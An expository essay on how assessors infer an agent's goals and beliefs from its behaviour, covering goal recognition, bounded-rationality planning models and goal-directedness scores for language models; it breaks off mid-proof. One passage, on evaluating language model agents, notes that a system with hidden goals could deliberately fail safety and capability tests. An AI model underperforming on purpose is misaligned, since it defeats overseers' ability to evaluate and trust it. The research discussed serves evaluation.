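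The attendant who wants to cure and the one who wants to kill but thinks the labels are swapped both give vials labelled "medicine" and withhold vials labelled "poison". Because their policies are the same, any score that depends only on the policy and the objective model is the same for both, and no threshold on that score can separate them.

Cano Córdoba considers a car whose camera misreads 30 as 80 on speed-limit signs. It drives at 80 km/h in 30 km/h zones and so shows evidence of intentional speeding, although it is trying to obey the limit. He accepts this as a limitation but thinks the verdict is still useful, because for other road users the fault is "functionally equivalent" to deliberate speeding. That is reasonable for deciding whether the manufacturer should answer for the danger. But this car needs a different repair from one that speeds deliberately, and the two would behave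 differently if someone replaced the sign with one the camera could read. To predict what the car will do next, an assessor therefore still needs to know what it believes.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score that does not assume the agent is nearly optimal. For each level of success an agent could have at a goal, the method takes the most random policy that achieves it. The score is how much better the best of these policies predicts the agent's choices than chance does. For example, a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time scores 0.19. Moving at random would score 0, and always moving towards the cheese would score 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

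This score accounts for partial observability because it compares choices given what the agent observes. An attendant who follows the label makes the best choice for survival each time, and so gets the maximum survival score of 0.69. The score for death is also 0.69, since MacDermott and colleagues count the worst policy for a goal as just as directed as the best one. They mention making the score negative when the agent does worse than random, which would give −0.69 for death and correctly separate the two outcomes. But the probabilities still come from the assessor's model. If someone has swapped the labels on the batch without the attendant knowing, following them is the worst policy for survival, and the two scores swap signs. The score also does not help with the courier, because speeding is as good a way to set off cameras as to deliver on time.

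### Recognising goals from the agent's belief state

If the assessor does know what the agent believed, it is possible to compare rival goals directly. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Goal Recognition over POMDPs* (2011), showed how to do this for partially observable Markov decision processes. Their method gives each candidate goal G a probability in the light of the observed actions O, using Bayes' rule:

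P(G | O) ∝ P(O | G) × P(G)

P(G) is the probability of the goal before the assessor sees any actions. To find P(O | G), a planning program first works out the expected cost of reaching G from each belief state the agent might be in. The method then assumes that the agent tends to choose cheaper actions but sometimes makes mistakes:

P(action | belief state, G) ∝ exp(−β × expected cost of reaching G after that action)

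With a large β, the agent almost always picks the most efficient action, while with a β near zero it chooses almost at random. Because the assessor may have missed some of the agent's actions, the method simulates many complete runs for each goal and calculates the share that contain the observed actions in the right order.

In their example, an agent wants item A, item B or both, with prior probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Item A is in drawer 1 with probability 0.6 and in drawer 2 with probability 0.4. Item B is in drawers 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. When an item is in the drawer the agent opens, the agent fails to notice it 20% of the time. An onlooker sees the agent open drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again, but doesn't see what it finds.

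Returning to drawer 1 makes sense given the agent's beliefs if it wants A and has missed it in both drawers. It must have overlooked A either in drawer 1 (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12) or in drawer 2 (0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08). Its credence that A is in drawer 1 is therefore 0.12/0.20 = 0.6 again, so drawer 1 is the best place to look. The method gives a probability of 0.53 that the agent wants A, 0.31 that it wants B and 0.16 that it wants both. Wanting A is now the most likely explanation, even if the agent never finds A.

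Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on this drawer problem, on a kitchen with five possible dishes, and on an office where the agent wants coffee, a printed article or both. When the assessor saw 30% of the actions, the method ranked the true goal as most likely in 77% of the drawer cases, 73% of the kitchen cases and all of the office cases. With 70% of the actions, the figures were 93%, 95% and 100%.

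These are good results, but the test cases came from the same models the method used to interpret them. The method assumes that the assessor knows everything about the agent's decision problem except the goal, including the agent's initial credences, how reliable its senses are, and what each action costs. The assessor also needs a complete list of possible goals and a prior probability for each. In goal recognition, "partial observability" often means only that the assessor misses some of the agent's actions, as *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Ramírez and Geffner allow for that and for an agent that cannot see the whole state, but not for an assessor who is wrong about the agent's beliefs.

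Prior probabilities help the assessor distinguish side effects from intended outcomes. A courier who wanted to set off cameras would also have driven at 70 km/h, so the speed alone does not favour either goal. But very few couriers want a speeding fine, so the assessor can give that goal a low prior. The intention quotient cannot incorporate this knowledge, because it assesses one outcome at a time.

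We can apply the same rule to the attendant by using utilities instead of costs. Suppose β is 5 and the assessor initially considers curing and killing equally likely goals. An attendant who trusts the "medicine" label would then give the vial with a probability of about 0.92 if the goal is to cure and 0.08 if it is to kill, so the assessor should be about 92% confident that the attendant meant to cure. If the assessor used the vial's true contents instead of the attendant's belief about them, the assessor would be about 88% confident that the attendant meant to kill.

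The first answer is right only for an attendant who trusts the label. If the assessor assumes that the attendant who thinks the labels are swapped also trusts the label, the assessor will again, but wrongly, arrive at 92% for a cure. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, warn more generally that predictions can be very unreliable when the assessor does not know, and cannot reconstruct, what an agent's decisions depend on. Ramírez and Geffner suggest an extension in which the assessor lists several possible initial belief states, gives each a prior probability, and infers the goal and the belief state together. They leave open what to do when the agent's model of the world differs from the assessor's.

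## Agents that cannot compute the best plan

Ramírez and Geffner's method allows for mistakes by the agent, but it assumes that the agent knows the expected cost of every action. Agents often don't have time to calculate these costs. To judge what such an agent was aiming at, an assessor needs some idea of how it decides what to do in limited time, and Michael Bratman's theory of intention provides one.

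### Settling things in advance

Bratman argued that people need intentions because they cannot deliberate afresh at every moment. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), Bratman, Israel and Pollack turned this argument into a design for artificial agents. The longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine its assumptions. An agent that weighed every option at every moment would often reach the right answer too late to use it.

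An intention saves some of this work. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting no longer has to consider whether to go, only how to get there. They can ignore invitations that clash with the meeting and make other plans assuming they will be there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists further advantages that Bratman saw in deciding early. People can decide before a moment when they will have no time to think or will think badly, and they can coordinate long projects with other people and with their own later selves.

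Plans meant to save an agent time have to be partial, because nobody can foresee every detail. A person can decide to buy a book today and leave open which route to take to the shop and which card to pay with. Plans also have to be fairly stable, since an agent that kept reconsidering them would lose the time they save.

### The filter and the repair robot

In the design of Bratman and colleagues, an agent handles new options as follows:

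1. One process looks at the agent's partial plans and proposes ways to fill them in. Another proposes options when the agent notices a change in its surroundings.
2. A compatibility filter checks each option against the existing plans. Compatible options go forward to deliberation.
3. An override mechanism checks the same options for signs of a serious problem or opportunity. If an incompatible option shows one, it goes forward too, and the plan it conflicts with is open for reconsideration.
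4. Deliberation weighs the options that got through and adds the chosen one to the agent's plans.

The agent never deliberates about an incompatible option that fails to trigger the override. Checking for a trigger has to take less computation than deliberating, or the agent might as well deliberate about everything. Cariani points out in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that the override must therefore be an imperfect guide to what deliberation would choose, because a perfect one would make deliberation unnecessary. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when an incompatible option looks valuable enough in one respect that takes almost no computation to check.

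Bratman and colleagues illustrate the design with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a faulty display by replacing its picture tube and brings a new tube.

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Was it worth it? |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned down | Reconsiders, and turns it up | Yes, this saves an expensive tube |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Reconsiders, and repairs it | No, the thinking cost more than it gained |
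| The old tube is repairable, but replacement is better | Reconsiders, and replaces it anyway | No, the thinking changed nothing |
| A different spare tube, worse than Rosie's | Keeps to the plan | Yes |
| A different spare tube, slightly better, and easy to compare | Keeps to the plan | No, a quick comparison would have paid |
| A different spare tube, slightly better, but slow to compare | Keeps to the plan | Yes, comparing would have displaced more important work |

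In the last case, Rosie fits the inferior tube but would have chosen the better one within reach after thinking about it. Bratman and colleagues hold that this does not show Rosie is badly designed, because thinking and then switching would have been worse overall than carrying on. Even the mistake in the row above is hard to prevent by design, because an override sensitive enough to catch every small improvement would also trigger much useless deliberation.

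If the benefits of stable plans give the agent a reason to carry out each one, a foolish decision can create a reason to act on it. If they don't, the agent seems to have good reasons for keeping an irrational habit of sticking to plans. Bratman has revised his account to address this dilemma, and philosophers still disagree about whether he has succeeded. An assessor can leave the question open, because either way Rosie fitted the inferior tube in order to repair the display.

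Failing to take the best action is weak evidence against an aim unless the better action was both much better and easy to find. Suppose a supervisor thinks it equally likely that Rosie is trying to do good repairs and that Rosie does not care about their quality. In cases like the last one, a conscientious robot of this design might fit the inferior tube 80% of the time, and an indifferent one always would. After seeing Rosie fit it, the supervisor's credence in indifference should rise from 0.5 to 1/(1 + 0.8), or about 0.56. Replacing the tube when the contrast was merely turned down would be much stronger evidence of indifference. If a conscientious robot did that only 5% of the time, and an indifferent one always did, the credence would rise to about 0.95.

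### Treating errors as noise

To put figures on such judgements, an assessor needs a rule for how often agents err. The usual one, which goes back to work by Duncan Luce in 1959, makes better actions exponentially more likely:

P(action) = exp(β × value of the action) / Σ exp(β × value of each available action)

This is the noisy-choice rule, also called Boltzmann rationality. Ramírez and Geffner used the same rule with costs instead of values. A larger β again means fewer errors.

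The attendant with the trolley shows what the rule can do. With β = 1 and the expected survivors as before (9 for treating all ten patients, 8 for eight and 4 for none), it gives these probabilities:

| Option | If the attendant wants survivors | If the attendant wants deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all ten | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| Treat eight | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Treat none | 0.005 | 0.98 |

An attendant who wants survivors is about 15 times as likely to treat eight patients as one who doesn't. An assessor who started at even odds should now be 94% confident that the attendant was trying to save the patients, but under the definitions built on causal models, this attendant intended nothing.

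The rule does worse when the attendant makes the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose the attendant never thinks of making a second trip to the cupboard and so treats exactly eight patients every day. The value of β that best fits this record is about 0.28. An attendant with that value would treat all ten patients on half of all days and nobody on one day in eight, but the real attendant never does either. The assessor has therefore mistaken a gap in the attendant's planning for a weak and erratic concern for the patients.

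Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, explain that the problem arises because the rule bases an action's probability on its true value, regardless of how hard that value is to discover. They imagine an agent in a maze that goes to an orange star rather than a blue one when both are easy to find. If someone rearranges the walls so that the route to the orange star is just as long but harder to work out, the agent goes to the blue star. The rule gives the same probabilities in both mazes, so it cannot explain the switch. An agent that can look only a few moves ahead would behave this way while still preferring orange.

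The problem also affects systems that learn what people want from their choices. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) explains that standard methods treat β as a fixed measure of how noisy human feedback is overall. A reward model fitted this way can reproduce people's biases as if they were preferences.

### A planner that stops searching early

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, put the errors into the planning instead of the choice of action. Their simulated agent works like this:

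1. It has a goal from a known list, with a prior probability for each.
2. When it needs a plan, it draws a random search budget, which is the number of states it will examine before it stops. With the settings in their main tests, the average is about 38.
3. It searches for a route. For each state it could examine next, it adds the cost of getting there to a rough estimate of the distance left to the goal, and it tends to examine states with a low total. A noise setting controls how often it picks a less promising one.
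4. When it reaches the goal or exhausts the budget, it adopts the route to the last state it selected. This may be only part of the way.
5. It carries out that partial plan without further thought, and searches again only when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

A bad plan therefore affects several actions in a row, as it does in people. The agent can also waste a resource it will need later, because its search stopped before finding that need.

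The assessor runs many simulated planners side by side, each with its own goal and plan, to infer the agent's goal. After each observed step, it gives more weight to the planners that predicted the step and less to the others. It occasionally replaces planners that have done badly with copies of better ones, and may give some planners a new goal or make them replan from the point where they went wrong. The probability of a goal is the share of the total weight held by planners with that goal. No planner has to solve the whole problem, because each extends its plan only when the agent has reached the end of it.

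Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this method with one that uses the noisy-choice rule and must calculate the value of states for every possible goal. They also tested a version of the noisy-choice method that had the agent's whole path in advance, an artificial advantage that let it concentrate on the states that mattered. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of the path, and the average computing time per step.

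| Problem | Limited search | Noisy choice | Noisy choice, path known beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, 3 goals | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, keys and gems, 3 goals | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7 s |
| Spelling words with blocks, 5 goals | 91%, 4 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2 s |
| Attacks on computer servers, 20 goals | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6 s |

The ordinary noisy-choice method was best on the small taxi problem. On the gem and server problems it did no better than guessing, because it could not finish calculating the values. The version with advance knowledge was more accurate than limited search on all four problems at this stage, but an assessor watching events unfold could not use it. In the gem maze, it had also been much less accurate after a quarter of the path, identifying the goal 44% of the time against 74% for limited search. These figures mainly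 show that an assessor can avoid computing perfect plans by not assuming that the agent plans perfectly.

The non-optimal paths in these tests came from the same kind of simulated planner that the method assumes, which made the task easier. When five people produced the paths instead, the method still ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem maze and 73% with the blocks. In a pilot study, eight other people watched ten paths through the gem maze, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful, and judged what the agent wanted. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the limited-search method and 0.51 with the advantaged noisy-choice method. Eight people are too few to settle how humans infer goals, but a larger study soon followed.

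### A key wasted on the first door

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses the same maze. It contains three coloured gems, some behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In one sequence, the agent wants the red gem, which is behind two doors. It uses a key on the first door without collecting two other keys it could have reached. It then walks up to the second door and cannot open it. The yellow gem is the only one it can still get.

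A simplified version shows how much the verdict depends on the assessor's assumptions about planning. Suppose the agent is equally likely to want red or yellow, every step carries a penalty of 1, and the agent opens the first red door. If it wants yellow, going to open that door wastes 2 steps. If it wants red, opening the door now ruins its chances, which the assessor counts as 10 steps worse than fetching the other keys first.

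| Assessor's assumption | Chance of opening the door if it wants red | If it wants yellow | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planning, no slips | 0 | 0 | None, since neither goal explains the action |
| Perfect planning with noisy choice, β = 1 | 0.00005 | 0.12 | Yellow, over 99.9% |
| 70% of searches for red stop before the second door | 0.70 | 0.12 | Red, 85% |

The second assessor reasons that nobody who wanted the red gem would put it out of reach, so the agent must have wanted yellow and taken a small detour. This repeats the error of judging the attendant by the true contents of the vial, because the assessor relies on a consequence of opening the door that the agent never worked out. The third assessor's verdict does not depend much on the 70% figure, because red remains the more likely goal as long as an agent that wants it would overlook the second door more than 12% of the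 time.

Human observers agreed with the third assessor. Alanqary and colleagues analysed the judgements of 18 people, who on average recognised that the agent wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, although they could see that it would never reach the gem. The limited-search model gave the same result, while the noisy-choice model assigned less probability to the red gem and more to the yellow one.

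Their version of the model allows for two other kinds of mistake. An agent may carry out the wrong action by accident, or may temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one. In a second experiment, 27 people watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell a word. When it spelled "paer", they inferred it was trying to spell "pear". The noisy-choice model gave "reap" a higher probability, because "reap" takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

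Across 16 sequences in each experiment, the full model's correlation with average human judgements was 0.87 for the gems and 0.86 for the blocks. The noisy-choice rule matched people slightly better than the full model when the gem-seeking agent had taken only a few false steps, and it did well on short-sighted block plans that took only one or two moves to undo. Alanqary and colleagues compare someone who takes one step out of the house before turning back for their keys with someone who walks all the way to the bus stop first. The noisy-choice rule can represent the first case, which looks like a slip, but not the second, which looks like a failure of planning.

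These correlations measure agreement with people, who might all make the same mistake about an agent. But in this experiment the designers had set the agent's true goal, and in the dead-end case people identified it correctly, though they could not always say what had gone wrong. When asked about sequences that contained a mistake, 81% noticed that there had been one with the gems and 70% with the blocks.

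### Estimating the limits themselves

So far the assessor has had to guess how far the agent looks ahead. Jacob and colleagues estimate both this depth and the agent's goal from its behaviour. Their method uses search procedures that can stop at any point and still return an action. Testing every depth takes no longer than testing the greatest, because the assessor runs the search once to that depth and records the action it would return at each depth along the way. The assessor then compares these actions with what the agent did.

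In mazes with simulated agents, the method recovered the agents' search budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of their next moves, against 20% for the noisy-choice rule. Those agents searched exactly as the method assumed. In human chess, a harder test, the method predicted 44.2% of moves when it grouped players by rating, barely more than the 43.8% predicted by a strong rival that varied how players explore the game tree. The estimated budgets are more interesting than the predictions because they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game, as they should if they measure how much a player thinks. But everyone in these games was trying to win, so the experiment shows only that an assessor can estimate a player's limits when the goal is known. It leaves open whether an assessor could infer both from behaviour.

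An agent's memory can also be limited. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, simulated agents in a T-shaped maze. Each agent can look at an object in a side room and must then go to the arm of the T that contains the same object. At each step, the agent has a fixed chance of forgetting the object. An agent with a perfect memory looks once and goes straight to the correct arm. One with a 40% chance of forgetting takes extra looks, and one with a 70% chance goes back to check again. An agent that forgets at once doesn't look and picks an arm at random.

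That last agent wants the reward as much as the others do, but checking where to go would be a waste of time because it can't remember the result. It would look indifferent to anyone who assumed it could remember, because the check is easy and it skips it. Similarly, ignoring a label is strong evidence against an attendant's good intentions only if the attendant could have used the information on it.

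By watching 100 steps, Zhu and colleagues could estimate an agent's probability of forgetting with an average error of less than 0.01. Early on, their method could not tell whether one agent's probability was 0.4, the true value, or 0.6, because both lead to similar actions. The assessor already knew the maze, the reward and how memories decay, and had to estimate only the probability of forgetting.

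Other recent methods drop some of these assumptions. *GRAIL* (2026) does not specify how the agent plans. It learns from examples how imperfect agents with each goal behave, so the assessor can expect their systematic errors. With six possible goals and only 10% of the path visible, versions of this method scored between 0.42 and 0.47, against 0.31 for an earlier method that assumes nearly optimal behaviour. However, it needs examples from agents whose goals are already known. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) keeps the limited planner but removes the fixed list of goals. It represents the goal of a person demonstrating a task to a robot as a short computer program, which can include subgoals and their order.

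An agent may also improve while the assessor watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that they like thrillers. If the assessor knows only that the learner's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero, the assessor can learn which choice is best for that person by copying their latest one. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee to learn how much the person values the alternatives. Someone who has settled on thrillers may behave the same whether they find comedies nearly as good or unbearable. If the learner follows the noisy-choice rule, however, and their estimates of the values become accurate, the frequencies of their choices do reveal the values. Someone who still picks a comedy now and then likes comedies not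 much less than thrillers. An assessor who knows what produces an agent's errors can therefore learn more from them than from perfect behaviour.

### Whether allowing for error can excuse anything

An assessor who may assume limits on an agent's planning might assume whatever limits give the desired answer. Suppose an heir gives a patient a vial clearly labelled "poison". A defender could claim that the heir was trying to cure the patient but stopped planning just before considering the label. By choosing the search budget, the noise and the rough estimates that guide the search, an assessor could make almost any action look like an honest attempt at almost any goal. Provably, an assessor cannot separate an agent's goals from its biases using behaviour alone.

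The best reply is to look for evidence of the limits outside the behaviour in dispute. For example, a chess clock shows how long a player had to think, regardless of the purpose of the move. Another check is whether the same limits apply across cases. Alanqary and colleagues fitted one set of limits to all 16 sequences in each experiment, so they could not invent a new weakness to explain each mistake. The heir's defender would likewise have to show that the heir overlooks large labels on other occasions, including when reading them would be profitable.

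Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, made this reply into a measurement. They gave language models tasks with toy blocks and tested separately the abilities that each task required, such as estimating a block's height from noisy measurements. From these results they calculated how well the model would do on the whole task if it used its abilities fully. Their score is:

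goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm and the best pairs average 17.5 cm, but the assessor estimates that the model's measuring errors limit it to an average of 17 cm. If its towers average 17 cm, it scores 1, although it often misses the best pair. If they average 16 cm, it scores 0.5, and its measuring errors don't explain the 1 cm shortfall. A score above 1 would show that the assessor had underestimated the model's abilities and allowed too much for error.

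Everitt and colleagues tested models available in spring 2025 and found that most scored below 1 on some tasks. Models often took fewer measurements when estimating heights was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. They interpret this as a failure to use an ability the model has. But the model might instead lack the ability to keep track of several subtasks at once, which testing each subtask separately would not detect.

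Researchers can also vary the difficulty of a task and examine the agent's internal activity. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model move through grids towards a goal square. The model made more mistakes when the grids were larger or had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. A model that was not trying to reach the goal would have no obvious reason to show this pattern. The researchers also recovered a rough map of the model's position and the goal's from its internal activity, and its moves broadly fitted that map.

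Some of the model's errors were far from random. When the grid contained a key that opened nothing, 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. It might have wanted the key, or wrongly expected to need it. To tell which, an assessor could remind the model that there is no door and check whether it still moves towards the key. The same approach works for the attendant with the trolley. If the attendant treats all ten patients after hearing about the second trip, they had overlooked that option, but if they still stop at eight, there must be another explanation.

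All this evidence is less reliable if the agent has a reason to appear limited. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with hidden goals might fail a safety test because failing serves those goals. Such a system could also deliberately fail the separate tests of its abilities. A chess player can likewise lose a few games on purpose to lower their rating, but they cannot change how much time they had on the clock.

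## Inferring goals and beliefs together when both are unknown

An assessor who knows either what an agent wants or what it believes can often work out the other. Inferring both together is harder, because a single action fits many pairs of goal and belief. For example, an attendant who gives a patient a vial of poison may want to cure the patient and think the vial holds medicine, or may want the patient dead and know it holds poison.

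Suppose a vial labelled "medicine" holds poison, and an assessor who knows this sees an attendant give it to a patient. Beforehand, the assessor thought there was a 0.01 chance that the attendant wished the patient harm and, independently, a 0.05 chance that the attendant knew about the poison. An attendant who doesn't know about the poison trusts the label. Each kind of attendant does what suits their goal and belief with probability 0.95.

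| Goal | Belief about the vial | Prior probability | Chance of giving it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cure | medicine | 0.9405 | 0.95 | 0.893475 |
| Cure | poison | 0.0495 | 0.05 | 0.002475 |
| Harm | medicine | 0.0095 | 0.05 | 0.000475 |
| Harm | poison | 0.0005 | 0.95 | 0.000475 |

The products add up to 0.8969, and the two rows for harm contribute 0.00095 of that, so the probability that the attendant wishes harm is now about 0.001. Seeing the attendant hand over poison has made malice ten times less likely, because most attendants who wished harm would also have trusted the label and withheld the vial.

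An assessor who assumes that the attendant knew about the poison uses only the second and fourth rows. The probability of harm is then 0.000475/(0.000475 + 0.002475), or about 0.16, some 150 times higher. The act also lowers the probability that the attendant knew from 0.05 to about 0.003, because few people who knew would have given the vial. If a witness later proves that the attendant did know, the probability of harm rises to 0.16.

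Assuming that goal and knowledge are independent favors the attendant, because people who want to poison someone have a reason to find out which vials hold poison. If 80% of attendants who wished harm knew which vials held poison, the probability that this attendant wished harm, given the vial they gave, would be about 0.009 instead of 0.001.

### The student and the food trucks

People make joint inferences of this kind without doing any arithmetic. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues studied these inferences in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), using short animations of a student looking for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes come to a campus that has two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot when he leaves his office, but a building hides the far spot. He walks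 past the Korean truck and around the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

Viewers judged that he liked Mexican food best and Lebanese food least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot. They attributed to him a desire for something that appeared nowhere in the scene. The model that Baker and colleagues built to explain these judgements works as follows:

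1. It lists possible values that the student might put on each truck and possible beliefs he might start with about the far spot, all roughly equally likely.
2. It assumes that the student sees everything in his line of sight and updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule.
3. For each pair of values and starting beliefs, it calculates how likely he would be to take the path he took. He weighs lunch against a small penalty for every step and follows the noisy-choice rule.
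4. It applies Bayes' rule again to find which pairs best explain the path.

In symbols:

P(beliefs, desires | path) ∝ P(path | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

A stronger desire can make the same action worthwhile on a weaker belief. Suppose that looking at the far spot adds 4 steps to the trip, and that the student would walk 10 steps further for Mexican food than for Korean. Looking is then worthwhile if his credence that the Mexican truck is there is above 0.4. If he would walk 40 steps further, a credence above 0.1 is enough. An assessor therefore can't tell from the detour alone whether he was very keen on Mexican food or fairly confident of finding it.

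Baker and colleagues generated 78 animations by varying the trucks, buildings, starting point and path. They analysed the 73 that made sense as the behaviour of a rational agent. Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in each. The table shows how well the average ratings correlated with the full model and three alternative models.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
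| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking carries no penalty | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Direction of movement only, no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The model that assumed true beliefs could not predict judgements about beliefs, and it was also worse at predicting judgements about desires. A student who already knew that the Lebanese truck was in the far spot would have had no reason to walk there and back, so the model had to treat much of his path as a mistake.

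The model based on movement alone did as well as the full model on beliefs, though only after the researchers fitted ten weights to people's answers. For desires, the full model predicted the differences between seven broad types of scenario but none of the variation within them. The ratings can show only that the model agrees with people, because the student was a triangle on a screen and had no real lunch preferences to check the answers against.

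In a second experiment, Baker and colleagues told participants which food carts an agent preferred, hid the carts, and asked them to infer each cart's location from the agent's path. The full model's correlation with participants' answers was 0.91, against 0.63 for the model that assumed true beliefs. If an assessor knows an agent's goal and how its senses work, watching the agent can therefore reveal facts about the world that the assessor cannot see.

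### Temptation or ignorance

Leaving out the animations that no rational agent would have produced also left out one of the main difficulties, which is that people give in to temptation and abandon their plans. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015), the assessor has to infer an agent's preferences, its false beliefs and its inconsistency over time from the same few actions.

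The inconsistency comes from hyperbolic discounting, in which an agent divides the value of a reward by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* measures impatience. With *k* = 1 and the delay in days, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the agent takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth about 3.2 and $110 in 31 days about 3.4, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

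Alice sets off by the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop on the way. Another branch was closer to where she started. If she had wanted donuts all along, she should have gone to that branch, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. A naive agent, which does not foresee its own changes of mind, would do what she did. Beth heads to the café by a longer route that avoids the donut shop, as a sophisticated agent would if it foresaw the temptation.

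Ignorance can explain both paths too. Alice may not have known about the closer branch. Beth may have been heading for a noodle shop on her longer route, not knowing that it is closed today. Evans and colleagues found that people's explanations depended on what they knew about the agent's beliefs. Participants who knew that the agent was well informed, and had seen it choose the café twice before, rated temptation as the best explanation. Participants without this information wrote their own explanations, and more of them mentioned a false belief or a simple preference.

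Seeing several choices helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. In a third experiment, the agent ate donuts twice and took the long route to the café once. A model that left out temptation inferred that the agent preferred donuts. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, because it treated the detour as an attempt to avoid the donuts. Of 50 participants, 54% also chose the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so it is unclear whether most people would do the same, but the result shows that many people will infer a preference for the option an agent chose less often.

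### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Evans and colleagues had to decide in advance which departures from rationality to allow. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that we can't avoid this choice by considering every possible departure and preferring the simplest account that fits.

They divide an agent into a goal, *R*, and a planner, *p*, which turns a goal into a policy. The planner includes everything that shapes how the agent pursues its goal, such as false beliefs, biases and limited foresight. A planner and goal fit the agent if *p*(*R*) = π, where π is the agent's policy. To make the assessor's task easier, they assume the assessor already knows the whole policy, so more observation would add nothing.

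Take an attendant who does the best thing for patients in every situation, given what the attendant can see. All of these pairs fit:

| Goal | Planner |
|---|---|
| The patient lives | Picks the best option for the goal |
| The patient dies | Picks the worst option for the goal |
| None | Acts in this way whatever the goal |
| To act in exactly this way | Does whatever satisfies the goal at once |

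In fact, any goal fits any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the goal and produces the policy anyway. This much is easy to prove, and a preference for simple explanations would normally be the remedy. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out, and argue as follows:

1. Take the simplest pair that fits the policy. A few extra lines of program turn it into the policy itself, by applying the planner to the goal.
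2. A few more lines turn the policy into a trivial pair, such as "no goal, and a planner that always acts in this way".
3. The trivial pair is therefore hardly more complex than the simplest pair of all.
4. Reversing both the goal and the planner also takes only a few extra lines. "Wants the patient to live and chooses well" is therefore about as simple as "wants the patient to die and chooses as badly as possible".

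They also argue that a realistic account of a human is much more complex than the trivial ones, because it must describe each bias in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This last claim is a conjecture, but the fourth step does not depend on it.

The argument depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, the shortest program could output any chosen pair. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which simple operations, such as changing a sign, have short programs. That is a fair assumption, and anyone who rejected it would have to build the right answer into the language. Simplicity also fails to identify the right pair when it is measured by a program's running time as well as its length.

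Assessors nevertheless manage to infer goals, and people often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how sensibly they act, and that these assumptions don't come from observing behaviour. Every inference so far in this section has used such an assumption. The inference about the attendant assumed that people do what suits their goal and belief 95% of the time. If that figure were 5%, seeing the vial given would *raise* the probability of harm from 0.01 to about 0.09.

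### A goal for every system

Armstrong and Mindermann attribute all of an agent's mistakes to its planner. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, instead assume that the system chooses perfectly, and explain its behaviour by the world it supposedly believes it is in. Their work mathematically formalises Dennett's idea of treating a thing as a rational agent.

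In their framework, an attribution is an imagined environment that sometimes produces a success. This environment combines the system's beliefs and its goal, and it need not resemble the real one. The attribution is permissible if no other policy would have a better chance than the system's own of achieving at least one success there. The system may be unable to tell whether it has succeeded.

Every system has at least one permissible attribution. If success is impossible in the imagined environment, all policies are equally good, so even a tossed coin acts "optimally" there. An attribution that fits everything explains nothing, so it is natural to ask which systems have one for which their policy is the *only* optimal one. The answer is exactly the deterministic systems, those that never choose at random. McGregor, timorl and Virgo's *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) proves this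 in two parts:

- For any deterministic policy, imagine an environment that offers a 3/4 chance of success at every step while the system follows that policy, and no further chance once it departs from it. Following the policy leads to success eventually, with probability 1. Any other policy may depart from it before the first success and then never succeed.
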